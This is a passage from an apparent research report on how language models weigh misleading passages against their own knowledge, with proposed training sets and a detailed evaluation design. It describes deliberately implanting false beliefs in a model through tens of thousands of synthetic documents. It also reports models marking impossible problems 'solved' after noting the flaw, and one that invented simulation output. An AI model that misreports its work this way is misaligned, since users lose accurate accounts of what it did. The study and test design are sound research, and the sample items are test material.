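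Asking o4-mini for an explanation didn't solve the problem either. The researchers took 31 questions on which the model had switched from a correct answer to a false one under the Verify prompt. They told it to state what it knew, say whether the passage agreed, and then answer. On 27 of the questions, it adopted the false answer without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict.

### A warning that restores lost answers

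Another prompt did much better on the older events. It warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and said that the model's own knowledge took precedence. With this warning, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost under Verify. The other models recovered between 82% and 95% of theirs, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point from the basic prompt. Even with this warning, the five models still adopted the false answer on 13% to 54% of the questions they could answer correctly without a passage.

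On the later events, every model adopted more than 60% of the false passages under every prompt tested. Without a passage, the models could answer at most 10% of these questions, so they had little knowledge to check the passages against. Under Verify, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted fewer false answers, nearly always by abstaining, and it also abstained more often with true passages. The warning reduced o4-mini's false adoption from 82.3% to 75.2% on the 902 most recent questions, but also lowered its accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

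These high rates are less damning than they look, because a model has little basis for rejecting a single plausible article when it has no other information about the event, no named source and no way to search. Instructions can't supply the missing evidence, which has to come from a second source.

The warning that a passage contradicting the model's knowledge is probably wrong could also make the model reject true news, a danger this test can hardly detect. The warning is good advice about settled facts, such as whom Biden chose in 2020, but on the morning of January 3, 2026, a chatbot following it would have denied that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. Most of the later questions seem to ask for details the models had never learned, rather than facts that had changed since training, so the small loss of accuracy probably understates the risk.

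The results have other limits. All the questions are short, factual and in English. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and also judged the answers, although a second model agreed with 92% of its judgments in a sample of 200. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, any developer can repeat the useful part of the experiment by testing each new instruction on both true and false passages before adopting it.

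For a news assistant, neither the article nor the model's knowledge should win every time. An instruction could make the choice depend on the claim instead:

> Today is December 5, 2026, and your training data end in June. If the article makes a physical or engineering claim, first work out what the known limits allow, and list your assumptions. If it reports an event after June, don't treat your lack of a record as evidence against it. Look for independent reports. Give a probability and say what would change it.

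Nobody seems to have tested this wording. It leaves open whether to trust the physical reasoning or the news reports, but it depends on the model's ability to find the right limit, which is far from perfect.

### Instructions about sources

Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried several longer prompts in the experiment where websites gave models a different figure. Asking a model to first rate the site raised source discernment only slightly. Asking it to first decide whether its original answer was correct made it better at keeping correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved the measures of truth discernment.

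The researchers also tried a "Bayesian" prompt, in which they told the models to treat their previous answer as the prior and the site's reliability as the strength of the evidence, and to update "significantly" for a highly reliable site. Source discernment improved, but the models changed their answers too much and abandoned more of their correct answers, so truth discernment fell.

The prompt leaves out part of Bayes' rule because it gives the model a previous answer without requiring a probability for that answer. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to a figure being 40 rather than 80, and then a newspaper reports 80, with a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of 80. The odds in favor of 40 fall from 99:1 to 99:20, so the model should still assign 40 a probability of 83%. A "significant" update toward 80 would be a mistake, even though the newspaper is good. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning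 should therefore require the prior probability and the likelihood ratio as numbers.

The wording of a report also affects how much a model revises its estimate. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how far models revise a probability after reading one new sentence. For example, if people are carrying umbrellas over wet ground, it has probably rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The new sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, including some with recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the "Someone said that" version shifted the probability by 2 to 9 percentage points less. The right size for these revisions isn't known, but discounting hearsay is at least sensible. A search tool that summarizes "the company says its device makes 40 liters" as "the device makes 40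 liters" removes a cue that current models use.

Telling a model to ignore copies has been less successful. Schuster and colleagues added the sentence "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" to their prompts and asked the models to assess each source's credibility. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences.

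### What developers' guidelines say

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be as confident in a belief as the evidence and sound reasoning support, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. It also says Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of unreliable websites. Claude could therefore trust a physical argument over a respected source, or a good source over its own expectations.

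OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, says they should rely on evidence and express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. It also treats web pages and other tool results as untrusted by default. This mainly means that a model should not follow instructions hidden in the text, such as a request to send someone's passwords to a stranger. A newspaper article has no authority to give a model orders, but it can still be excellent evidence that a prime minister is under arrest, so a developer who took "untrusted" to mean "probably false" would be misreading the policy.

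Neither company ranks physical reasoning above news reports or the reverse. That seems right, but it means the model must weigh them using its own judgment, which depends on training. Users appear to want a similar approach. In a survey of 299 American chatbot users by Ashkinaze and colleagues, most agreed that a model should change its answer more for reliable sources and for claims that bring it closer to the truth, and should keep answers that are already correct.

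### Training a model to ignore repetition

Because prompting wasn't enough, Schuster and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt repeats a claim. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Their student and teacher both began as copies of the small model Gemma 3 4B.

1. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts. The plain prompt contains two conflicting tables from different sources, and the repeated prompt is the same except that one of the tables appears twice.
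2. They froze the teacher, so its weights never changed, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer on the plain prompt.
3. They ran the student on both prompts and measured how far its probabilities were from the teacher's.
4. They adjusted a small set of added weights in the student to reduce the total difference, called the loss:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain prompt, student on plain prompt) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain prompt, student on repeated prompt)

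D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 70% on the plain prompt. The untrained student does the same, so the first part of the loss is zero. But when the social media user's table appears twice, the student gives the government's answer only 40%. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18, and training raises the 40% toward 70%. The first part of the loss prevents the student from learning to ignore repetition by losing its source preferences altogether.

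The researchers trained the model on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables from newspapers and private individuals, then trained it briefly again using only the first part of the loss. They tested it on tables from government agencies and social media users, which the training had left out. When a government table competed with a repeated table that had no source, repetition originally shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points. After training, and with a prompt that asked the model to consider credibility, the shift was 9.55 points. This 79.2% reduction is the combined effect of training and prompting in one small model. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table.

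The student copies the teacher's source preferences, so if the teacher gives too much weight to a careless outlet, the student will too. The student may also undervalue real confirmation, since two reporters who each see soldiers outside a residence may write very similar sentences. Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates before they reach the model would have worked in their experiment. That seems the better first step for copied agency reports, with training reserved for copies that software can't easily detect.

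### Comparing confidence in the answer and the passage

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Yukun Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a more direct approach to conflicts between a passage and a model's own knowledge. The model first answers the question without the passage. In one version, it then compares, in written reasoning, how much confidence its answer and the passage each deserve. In the other, a program extracts measures of the model's confidence in each and applies a fixed rule to choose the answer.

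The written reasoning worked better for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, improving results by up to 24.2% over simply giving them the passage. The fixed rule worked better for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Training that model on examples of good and bad confidence reasoning, with the good ones marked as preferred, improved its results by an average of 8.9%.

Both versions fail when a model is confident for the wrong reason. For instance, a model with old training data may assign high confidence to the claim that a captured president is still in office. A system that compares confidence should therefore use the model's confidence that the fact still holds on the date in question.

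### Do models already follow Bayes' rule?

A model that followed Bayes' rule would weigh confidence and evidence correctly without a special procedure. Studies seem to disagree on how closely models follow it.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that had not yet been trained as assistants. In one example, a speaker's favorite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each name before and after the speaker says they like authors who observe society. They also measured the probability it gave that remark after each name. The ratio of those last two probabilities is the model's own likelihood ratio, which determines how far the odds should have moved.

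The correlation between the actual and correct changes was between 0.48 and 0.74 for the smallest and largest models in each family, and it rose steadily with size. But every model changed its estimates too little. In the largest model, with nearly 15 billion weights, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by only about three.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 for the probability, as a percentage, that a conversation would end a certain way or that an action was moral or culturally acceptable. The researchers used each model's stated prior and likelihoods to calculate the probability it should have given. The models typically missed this figure by 20 to 45 percentage points, sometimes changing their estimates too much and sometimes too little. They also gave an outcome a higher probability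 when the user said "I believe" it would happen, and the increase was usually larger than when the prompt attributed the same belief to someone else.

The best results are in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). In one task, a model has to identify which of eight invented proteins it has. The prompt gives the prior probabilities and states exactly how likely each result of each experiment is. By the end, models that had to answer without reasoning gave the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner. In a harder version, where no simple formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but made up the output when it couldn't run one. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the ideal reasoner.

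Part of the disagreement comes from whether the model can reason before answering. Imran and colleagues tested models without letting them reason first, and Atwell and colleagues asked for probabilities directly. The studies also use different standards. The forecasting test in which small models changed their forecasts too little compared them with human forecasters, while these two studies compared models with an exact calculation.

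The larger difference is that the protein task supplies every likelihood, so the model only has to combine them correctly, which current models can do. With a news story about a water device, the model has to estimate for itself how likely a magazine would be to print the story if it were false. It could estimate a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for a careless magazine, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still be badly wrong because the estimate was poor.

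Filbry and colleagues also found that models were much less consistent across separate chats than within one. When they asked for the probabilities of related events in separate chats, usually more than half of the sets contained contradictory answers. Within one chat, that share fell to about 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma. A news system that estimates the prior in one call and the likelihood ratio in another should therefore put both figures in a single context and multiply them in code.

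### Training toward an ideal reasoner

Atwell and colleagues used a model's own stated probabilities as the training signal, so they needed no record of what actually happened. In the simpler of their two methods, the model was trained on the answers that best matched its own prior and likelihoods. In the other, it was trained on pairs of candidate answers, with the better match marked as preferred.

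In the small model Llama 3.2 1B, both methods greatly reduced the extra influence of the user's opinion. But a third person's opinion, which had barely affected the original model, had more influence on the trained models. The total influence of someone else's opinion, counting both effects, fell by a third with the first method and by 40% with the second. When the researchers averaged five answers instead of taking one, the first method increased this total. Neither method corrects likelihoods that are wrong to begin with.

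A different approach is to calculate the best answer from the available evidence and train the model on it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined models trained this way on a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The model can't see the user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, which stay the same throughout, so it has to infer them from the user's earlier choices.

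One copy of the model Gemma 2 9B was trained on the flights that the user actually chose, and another on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The program is sometimes wrong, especially in early rounds, when it has data on few choices. Yet the copy trained on its recommendations matched the ideal recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the user's choices. Random guessing would match it 33% of the time.

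This measure favors the model trained on the program's recommendations, but the result has a plausible explanation. In the first round nobody can know the user's taste, so the user's true choice is partly random to the model. The program's answer depends only on evidence that the model also has. Similarly, a news model whose training rewards a firm "yes" to every weak rumor that happened to come true may learn to guess rather than weigh evidence.

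The researchers could also read an estimate of the user's preferences from each model's internal activity, and this estimate was more accurate in the model that learned from the Bayesian program. When they replaced the internal pattern for one set of preferences with the pattern for another, that model's recommendations usually changed as Bayes' rule requires, while the other model's hardly followed the change. The other model's internal activity also held information that its answers didn't fully reflect. When the researchers put the estimates decoded from it into the exact formula, the result matched the ideal recommendation 9 points more often than the model's own answers did.

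These results all come from one artificial task whose exact answer is easy to calculate. No program can calculate the ideal probability that a real news story is true, because nobody knows the error rate of every source.

### When the falsehood is in the training data

So far the false claim has been in the prompt, but a model can also learn one from false reports in its training data. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model on false claims. For each claim, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, then had a language model generate about 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result.

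The 24 claims tested ranged from plausible events to violations of basic science. One plausible claim was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A subtler, technical one was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. One that violated basic science was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The model used the plausible claims in related tasks and defended them against another model that argued the opposite. It mostly kept them even when the researchers told it that its training had included something false and to answer from first principles. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. A model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F mentioned that 350°F was the usual advice but still chose 450°F.

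Learned claims that contradicted basic science were less robust. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a smaller model, the researchers looked for an internal pattern that separated false claims from true ones. They found one for most of the false claims, but could not distinguish claims about the most plausible events from true ones.

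When researchers put false claims only in the prompt, the claims affected the model's work, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. A false article in a prompt is therefore easier to correct than a false story that has spread through the training data.

The result for recent events is less surprising given how the researchers chose those events. For the period after the model's cutoff, they had mostly picked startling true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version was that these hadn't happened. Before this training, the model often leaned toward the false version already, so for these events the training mainly strengthened a tendency to deny surprising news, the same error that ChatGPT made about Maduro.

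In practice, false reports seldom appear in 40,000 consistent documents without anyone disputing them. The *Bloomberg* story about spy chips came with detailed denials, and a model trained on both would probably learn that the story is disputed. But a minor false story that nobody corrects could do more damage, especially if news sites, forums and reference works all retell it. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents implanted a claim more effectively than paraphrases of a single text.

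A model is somewhat protected from learning false physics, because countless other documents depend on the correct laws. No comparable body of text contradicts a false report about an arrest. If a model learns such a report in training, an instruction to trust its own knowledge over documents will lead it to keep the false claim even when accurate reports contradict it. Developers should therefore remove duplicate reports before training, keep the date and source attached to each report, and include later corrections. They should also let the model look things up instead of relying on it to catch its own errors.

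### A proposal for a balanced training set

No published training method covers the whole problem of this report. What follows is a proposal, which nobody has tested.

Each training example would contain a claim, one or more reports of it, and the date. The model could search, calculate and run code before stating a probability that the claim is true. A proper scoring rule would determine its reward. Under such a rule, the model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating its confidence or answering 50% to stay safe.

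The choice of claims is at least as important as the scoring. If every startling claim in the training set were impossible, like the sealed power box, the model could get a perfect score by always answering 0% without reading the reports. It would then deny that the prime minister had been arrested. If every startling claim were true, the model could score perfectly by always answering 100%, and it would then believe the claim about the box. The scoring rule can't prevent this, because each habit is perfectly calibrated on the training set that produced it.

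Mixing the two helps only if there is no easier way to tell them apart. If all the false claims were physical and all the true ones political, the model would learn to doubt inventors and believe coups. The set needs examples like these in all four combinations:

| Subject | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A solar device with 30 square meters of collector makes 40 liters of water a day | A sealed box with no fuel powers a house for six months |
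| Institutional | Soldiers arrest the prime minister of a stable democracy | A forged video shows a minister announcing a coup |

Similar outlets should report all four in similar language. Some examples should come in pairs that differ in one important detail, such as the area of the collector or whether a second reporter saw the soldiers. The model then has to notice that detail to get both right. Other pairs should compare one report with three copies of it, so that the model learns to give both the same weight, but to give more weight to a second reporter who was there.

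For real events, the developer would use only stories with settled outcomes, and only from after the model's training cutoff, so that the model couldn't remember the answer. The developer could also invent small worlds in which each newspaper has a known error rate and some newspapers copy others. A program could then calculate the exact probability that each claim is true, and the developer could train the model on that probability instead of on whether the claim happened to be true.

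The flight experiment is a reason to include those invented worlds. Ordinary training on the correct next word already uses a proper scoring rule, yet the model trained on the user's true choices still did worse. This is probably because a single outcome is a very noisy guide to the right probability, so learning from outcomes alone takes far more examples. Training would still need real news, because a model can't learn from invented newspapers how often real magazines exaggerate.

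The developer would also need to correct for the proportion of true claims in the training set. Suppose half of the startling claims in the set are true, but only one in twenty of those that users ask about. The model would learn the higher rate, so if the reports are otherwise similar, a claim it rates as 50% likely to be true should be rated at about 5%. The developer could make this correction after training, but would first have to estimate how many of the startling stories that reach users are true, and that proportion can change quickly during a war or an election.

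## Testing whether a model resolves such conflicts well

After rewriting a model's instructions or training it further, a developer needs to know whether the model now judges startling reports better or has just become more suspicious. The test described here therefore counts both the false stories the model rejects and the true ones it accepts. Nobody seems to have run the test in this form, but most of its parts come from published experiments.

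### Crossing the claim with the source

The test varies the claim and the source separately, so a model can't get full marks by reading only the byline or by rejecting whatever sounds odd. According to *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, most earlier tests of whether models recognize impossible events compared those events with typical ones, so rejecting whatever sounded odd would have worked.

The table shows a sample item for each combination and the number of such items in a 200-item test. A strong source has its own access to the facts and a good record on that kind of claim. A weak one is anonymous, uninformed or promoting itself.

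| Claim | Strong source | Weak source |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a real constraint (false) | A national newspaper reports that a sealed box with no fuel powered a house for six months (25 items) | An anonymous blog reports that a device collects 40 liters of water a day from the air in a closed bedroom (25 items) |
| Seems ruled out, but practice has moved on (true) | A science magazine reports that someone has factored an 896-bit RSA number (25 items) | A travel blog says that Vietnam has 34 provinces, not 63 (25 items) |
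| Surprising but possible (true) | A news agency reports that US forces have captured the president of Venezuela (40 items) | A stranger on Twitter reports a helicopter over a quiet Pakistani town at one in the morning (10 items) |
| Surprising but possible (false) | A respected radio program broadcasts a contributor's invented details about a Chinese factory (10 items) | A journalist's own website says that he won a hot dog eating championship (40 items) |

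The helicopter was part of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. That event and several others in the table are too old to test current models properly, because the models learned the outcomes in training.

The items about outdated limits test whether a model treats an old record as a law of nature. Among the merely surprising claims, 80% of those from strong sources are true, compared with 20% of those from weak ones. If the shares were equal, a model would gain no accuracy by considering the source. Ashkinaze and colleagues made truth independent of the source. That isolates what changes a model's answer, but it also means their models could not become more accurate by trusting the better website.

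### Making sure the impossible items are impossible

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models problems about steel beams, which collapse above a certain load, and spinning disks, which burst above a certain speed. They calculated each limit by two independent methods, then set the stated load or speed a known percentage above the limit to make a problem impossible, or below it to make the problem possible. The possible problems measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 38 impossible problems in the main set and none of the 38 possible ones. GPT-6-Luna rejected 29 of the impossible problems but also 18 of the possible ones, so the first figure alone would overstate its ability to tell them apart.

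Even these problems left an assumption unstated, which is that standard theory uses the strength of the weaker section where two sections of a beam meet. With the stronger section's strength, 14 of the 20 impossible beams could have carried their loads, so a model that accepted such a load might have been reading the problem differently. When the rule was stated, Opus 5 still accepted 16 of the 20. The smallest violations, of 3% or less for beams, could also disappear if the reader treated the printed numbers as rounded.

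A news item should therefore make a claim that exceeds the limit by a wide margin, and it should rule out the obvious ways around that limit. Placing the water device in a closed bedroom does this, provided the article also rules out a hidden tank.

The tester should also check for accidental clues. In an earlier set of problems by the same researchers, the stated load or speed was almost enough to identify the impossible ones. Given one random impossible problem and one random possible one, choosing the one with the more suspicious-looking number would have identified the impossible problem at least 94% of the time. In the new set, the same method was close to chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) reports a similar problem with news. On one set of yes-or-no forecasting questions generated from news articles, even weak classifiers got more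 than 80% right. Before using the 200 items, the tester could train a simple program on the wording of the claims alone. If it predicts well which claims are true, the wording is giving away the answers and should be revised.

### What to record

For each item, the tester would do four things:

1. Ask for a yes-or-no answer and a probability without the report.
2. Supply the report in a new chat and ask again.
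3. Ask for the main reason, and check whether it names the right constraint or, for a possible claim, a relevant fact about the source.
4. Ask a practical question that depends on the claim, such as how to install the box.

The two probabilities show how much weight the model gave the report. Suppose it gives a surprising but possible claim a 1% chance, and raises this to 30% after a newspaper report. The odds have gone from 1:99 to 30:70, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 42. If the same claim on an anonymous blog raises the probability only to 5%, the implied ratio is about 5, so the model treated the newspaper's report as about eight times as strong. To make this comparison, the tester has to attribute some claims to both sources, in separate chats. For the sealed-box claim, the probability should stay near zero whichever source reports it.

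One answer may be a fluke, so it is better to ask each question several times and average the results. Lai and Huang list as a limitation that they asked each question without a passage only once.

The reason needs its own score because a model can notice a problem and ignore it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gave three recent models 30 impossible mechanics problems each, and they failed to reject 12 of the 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model described the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem, and still marked the original as "solved". For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out that a gauge reading contradicted the physics, then set the reading aside and carried on. Software that reads only the status would miss the warning.

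A model's reasons for rejecting a problem also show which rejections deserve no credit. The older open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 possible ones, each time on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models in that study identified the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

The test includes a practical question because the form of the request can change the result. In the later study of beams and disks, Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams when it had to fill in a full set of answers, although it calculated the limits very precisely in separate questions. When the researchers wrote new designs and asked only whether each load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. Testing an assistant only with "Could this be true?" might therefore overstate how well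 it handles users who ask how much the box would save them.

### Scoring the answers

The test should measure both the false adoption rate and the share of true reports that the model accepts. Here, the model accepts a report if it assigns the report a probability above 50%.

The Brier score measures how accurate the model's stated probabilities are. Each claim scores (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A model that gives a claim 80% scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. The final score is the average over all claims, and lower is better.

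To find the calibration error, the tester groups claims by the probability the model gave them, compares that probability with the share of each group that was true, and averages the gaps. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0% to 100 claims, 50 of which are true, and 80% to another 100, 80 of which are true. The gaps are 50 points and zero, so the calibration error is 25 points.

The table applies these scores to six simple policies on the 200 items, of which 100 are true and 100 false.

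| Policy | False reports accepted | True reports accepted | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 50 points |
| Always says 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 50 points |
| Always says 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Says 80% for strong sources, 20% for weak ones | 35% | 65% | 0.25 | 15 points |
| Says 0% if the claim seems ruled out, otherwise goes by source | 10% | 40% | 0.33 | 25 points |
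| Tells real limits from outdated ones, otherwise goes by source | 10% | 90% | 0.08 | 0 |

A model can score perfectly on true reports by always believing them, or on false reports by always rejecting them. It can also be perfectly calibrated by answering 50% every time, without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

The last two policies adopt equally few false reports. They differ only on the 50 true reports that seem ruled out, so without those items their scores would be identical. A developer who left those reports out could ship a model that denies every recent breakthrough.

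Even the best policy in the table makes mistakes, because strong sources are wrong about a fifth of the surprising claims and nothing in the items shows which ones. If a model scores much better than 0.08, the tester should suspect that it has seen the answers or found a clue in the wording.

Paleka and colleagues explain that Brier scores from different tests aren't comparable because they depend on what share of the claims are true. If only 5% were true, a model could answer 5% every time without reading anything and score 0.0475. It would have shown no skill, even though its score looks better than 0.08. It is safer to report the score for each kind of claim and source, next to the score a model would get by always answering with the share of claims that are true.

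Calibration can also make a useful forecast look bad. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecast that gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. This second forecast is more useful but worse calibrated, because one in five favorites won instead of one in ten.

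They recommend also reporting a logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A model that gives a real coup an 80% chance loses 0.22 points, and one that gives it 1% loses 4.6. At 0%, the loss is infinite. This severity seems appropriate for a news assistant, since flatly denying a real event does more harm than expressing doubt about it.

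### How sure to be of a result

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample of all the items it could have contained. For a score p on n independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 100 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16/100), or about 8 percentage points, so the model's true rate could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. For one combination with 25 items, the margin at the same score is about 16 points.

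This formula is unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true score and found that, with 100 items, the formula's 95% range contained that score only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a margin of error of zero when a model gets everything right. The paper recommends other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software. If a model rejects all 25 impossible claims from strong sources, the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%, so the model might still accept one such claim in ten.

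Items must also be independent for these margins to hold. If 100 items are four versions each of 25 stories, and a model tends to get all four versions right or all four wrong, the margin is closer to 16 points than 8. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the margin on one reading test.

Comparing two models on the same items gives a more precise result if the analysis uses item-by-item differences, as Miller advises. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 items right and the other gets 88. Treated as separate samples, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be chance. But if the models disagree on only 12 items, and the second is right on 10 of them, the item-by-item analysis reduces the margin to just under 7 points, and the second model is probably better.

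### How the answers leak

A test based on recent news works only if the model has no information about the outcome. Stated cutoff dates don't reliably ensure this. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no record of a meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, November 15. That answer might have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Using only events after the model's release date avoids the problem, as long as the developer hasn't added newer facts to the model's standing instructions.

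Telling a model to forget what it knows doesn't work well either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' forecasts on questions settled before their cutoffs with those on questions settled afterwards. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed slightly less than half of their advantage on the older questions. When the models also had to write out their reasoning, they rarely mentioned later events, so reading the reasoning wouldn't have revealed that they were still using later knowledge.

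Search can also leak later information. Testers often limit searches to pages from before a certain date, to recreate what a reader could have known then. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on almost 400 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. At least one page revealed major later facts for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. The answer itself appeared for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

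Some pages had old dates but new text, such as a missile database that went online in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. Others had old articles beside sidebars that linked to current news. Omissions can also be informative, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict running to 2025 mentioned no war. Paleka and colleagues add that search engines rank old pages using what people care about now. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date had no special link to politics until 2021.

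The leaks greatly improved scores. On 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, gpt-oss-120b's Brier score fell from 0.24 with clean pages to about 0.11 with the pages that leaked the most. The same model also judged which pages leaked, so its misreadings could have affected both steps, but human checkers mostly agreed with its judgments.

When later information leaks into a test built on startling news, it is often the correction. For example, a search about faster-than-light neutrinos that is supposed to exclude anything after October 2011 could easily return a page that mentions the faulty cable. The model would then seem to show good judgment in rejecting the result, when it had just read the retraction. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved copies of web pages as they stood on the date in question.

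### Wrong keys, invented outlets and AI judges

The answer key may be wrong. Yang and Wang mention an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert questions, that revised almost half of its items. For their own problems, they accepted a key only when two independent methods agreed to one part in a million. News reports have no equivalent check. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decided how forecasting questions had turned out. If 3 of the 100 "false" reports in the test are actually true, a model that accepts only those 3 appears to have a false adoption rate of 3%. Such mislabeled reports matter little when scoring a weak model, but they could account for most of a very good model's measured rate. The logarithmic score penalizes confident answers marked wrong so heavily that a few wrong keys can outweigh all the other results.

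Some reports are still disputed. An answer key that marked *Bloomberg*'s claim about spy chips at Apple and Amazon as "false", for example, would treat the dispute as settled. The tester should leave such claims out of the main score. Dropping them from the test would make it easier than judging real news, so a small separate set could accept any probability within a range, such as 2% to 20%, that reviewers agree on before seeing any model's answers.

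Attributing a false story to a real newspaper is unfair to the newspaper and risky if the story spreads outside the test. Lai and Huang warn that their false passages could pass for real reporting if someone separated them from their labels. An invented newspaper avoids these problems, but a model may recognize that no such paper exists and reject the report for that reason, or because the item looks like a test. A description such as "a daily newspaper with a circulation of 400,000" is less likely than an invented name to reveal that the source is made up. The tester can also include some genuine articles under the names of the newspapers that published them. If the model accepts those but rejects equally good reports from invented papers, the invented names are probably affecting its answers.

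Grading thousands of written reasons by hand is expensive, so testers often use another AI model as the judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead them. Nine models turned lists of facts into sentences, with some of the facts deliberately altered, and AI judges rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the sentences followed the lists. With Kimi K3 as the judge, sentences from altered facts scored 0.05 points lower than those from true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judging the same sentences, the difference was 0.18 points, which testers could have mistaken for a real weakness in the nine models.

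DeepSeek's ratings were within one point of human ratings 81% of the time on the sample used to tune its instructions, so the problem was hard to see from overall agreement. It became clearer on a fresh sample that people had labeled. Even Kimi's ratings were more generous than people's, by 0.35 points on true facts and 0.16 on altered ones. A judge's ratings can therefore agree with people's quite well overall and still be biased in the comparison being tested.

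An AI judge with the same outdated knowledge as the tested model could approve a wrong reason for rejecting a startling but true report. Most of the scoring doesn't need a judge, because a program can read the yes-or-no answer and the probability from fixed fields. To check how well the judge scores the model's reasons, people should label a sample from every combination of claim and source, and the tester should compare the judge's scores with those labels separately for each combination. Using a judge from a different developer helps, though Lai and Huang caution that two AI judges may still share errors.

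### What existing benchmarks leave out

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) has the most misleading score for this purpose. It measures whether a model sticks to the text it receives, using about 4,900 questions in three groups. In one group, the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In another, two documents disagree and the model should reply "conflict". The third group, called counterfactual, has about 1,000 school science questions. For each, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer.

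One of these questions asks why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes the magnetic properties of wood, and "Wood is magnetic" is marked correct while "Wood is buoyant" is marked wrong. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, so this is a fair test of following instructions. It would also suit a company that wants answers only from its own manual. But the test counts false adoption as success, so a developer who trained a news assistant to score higher on it would be training it to believe the article about the sealed box.

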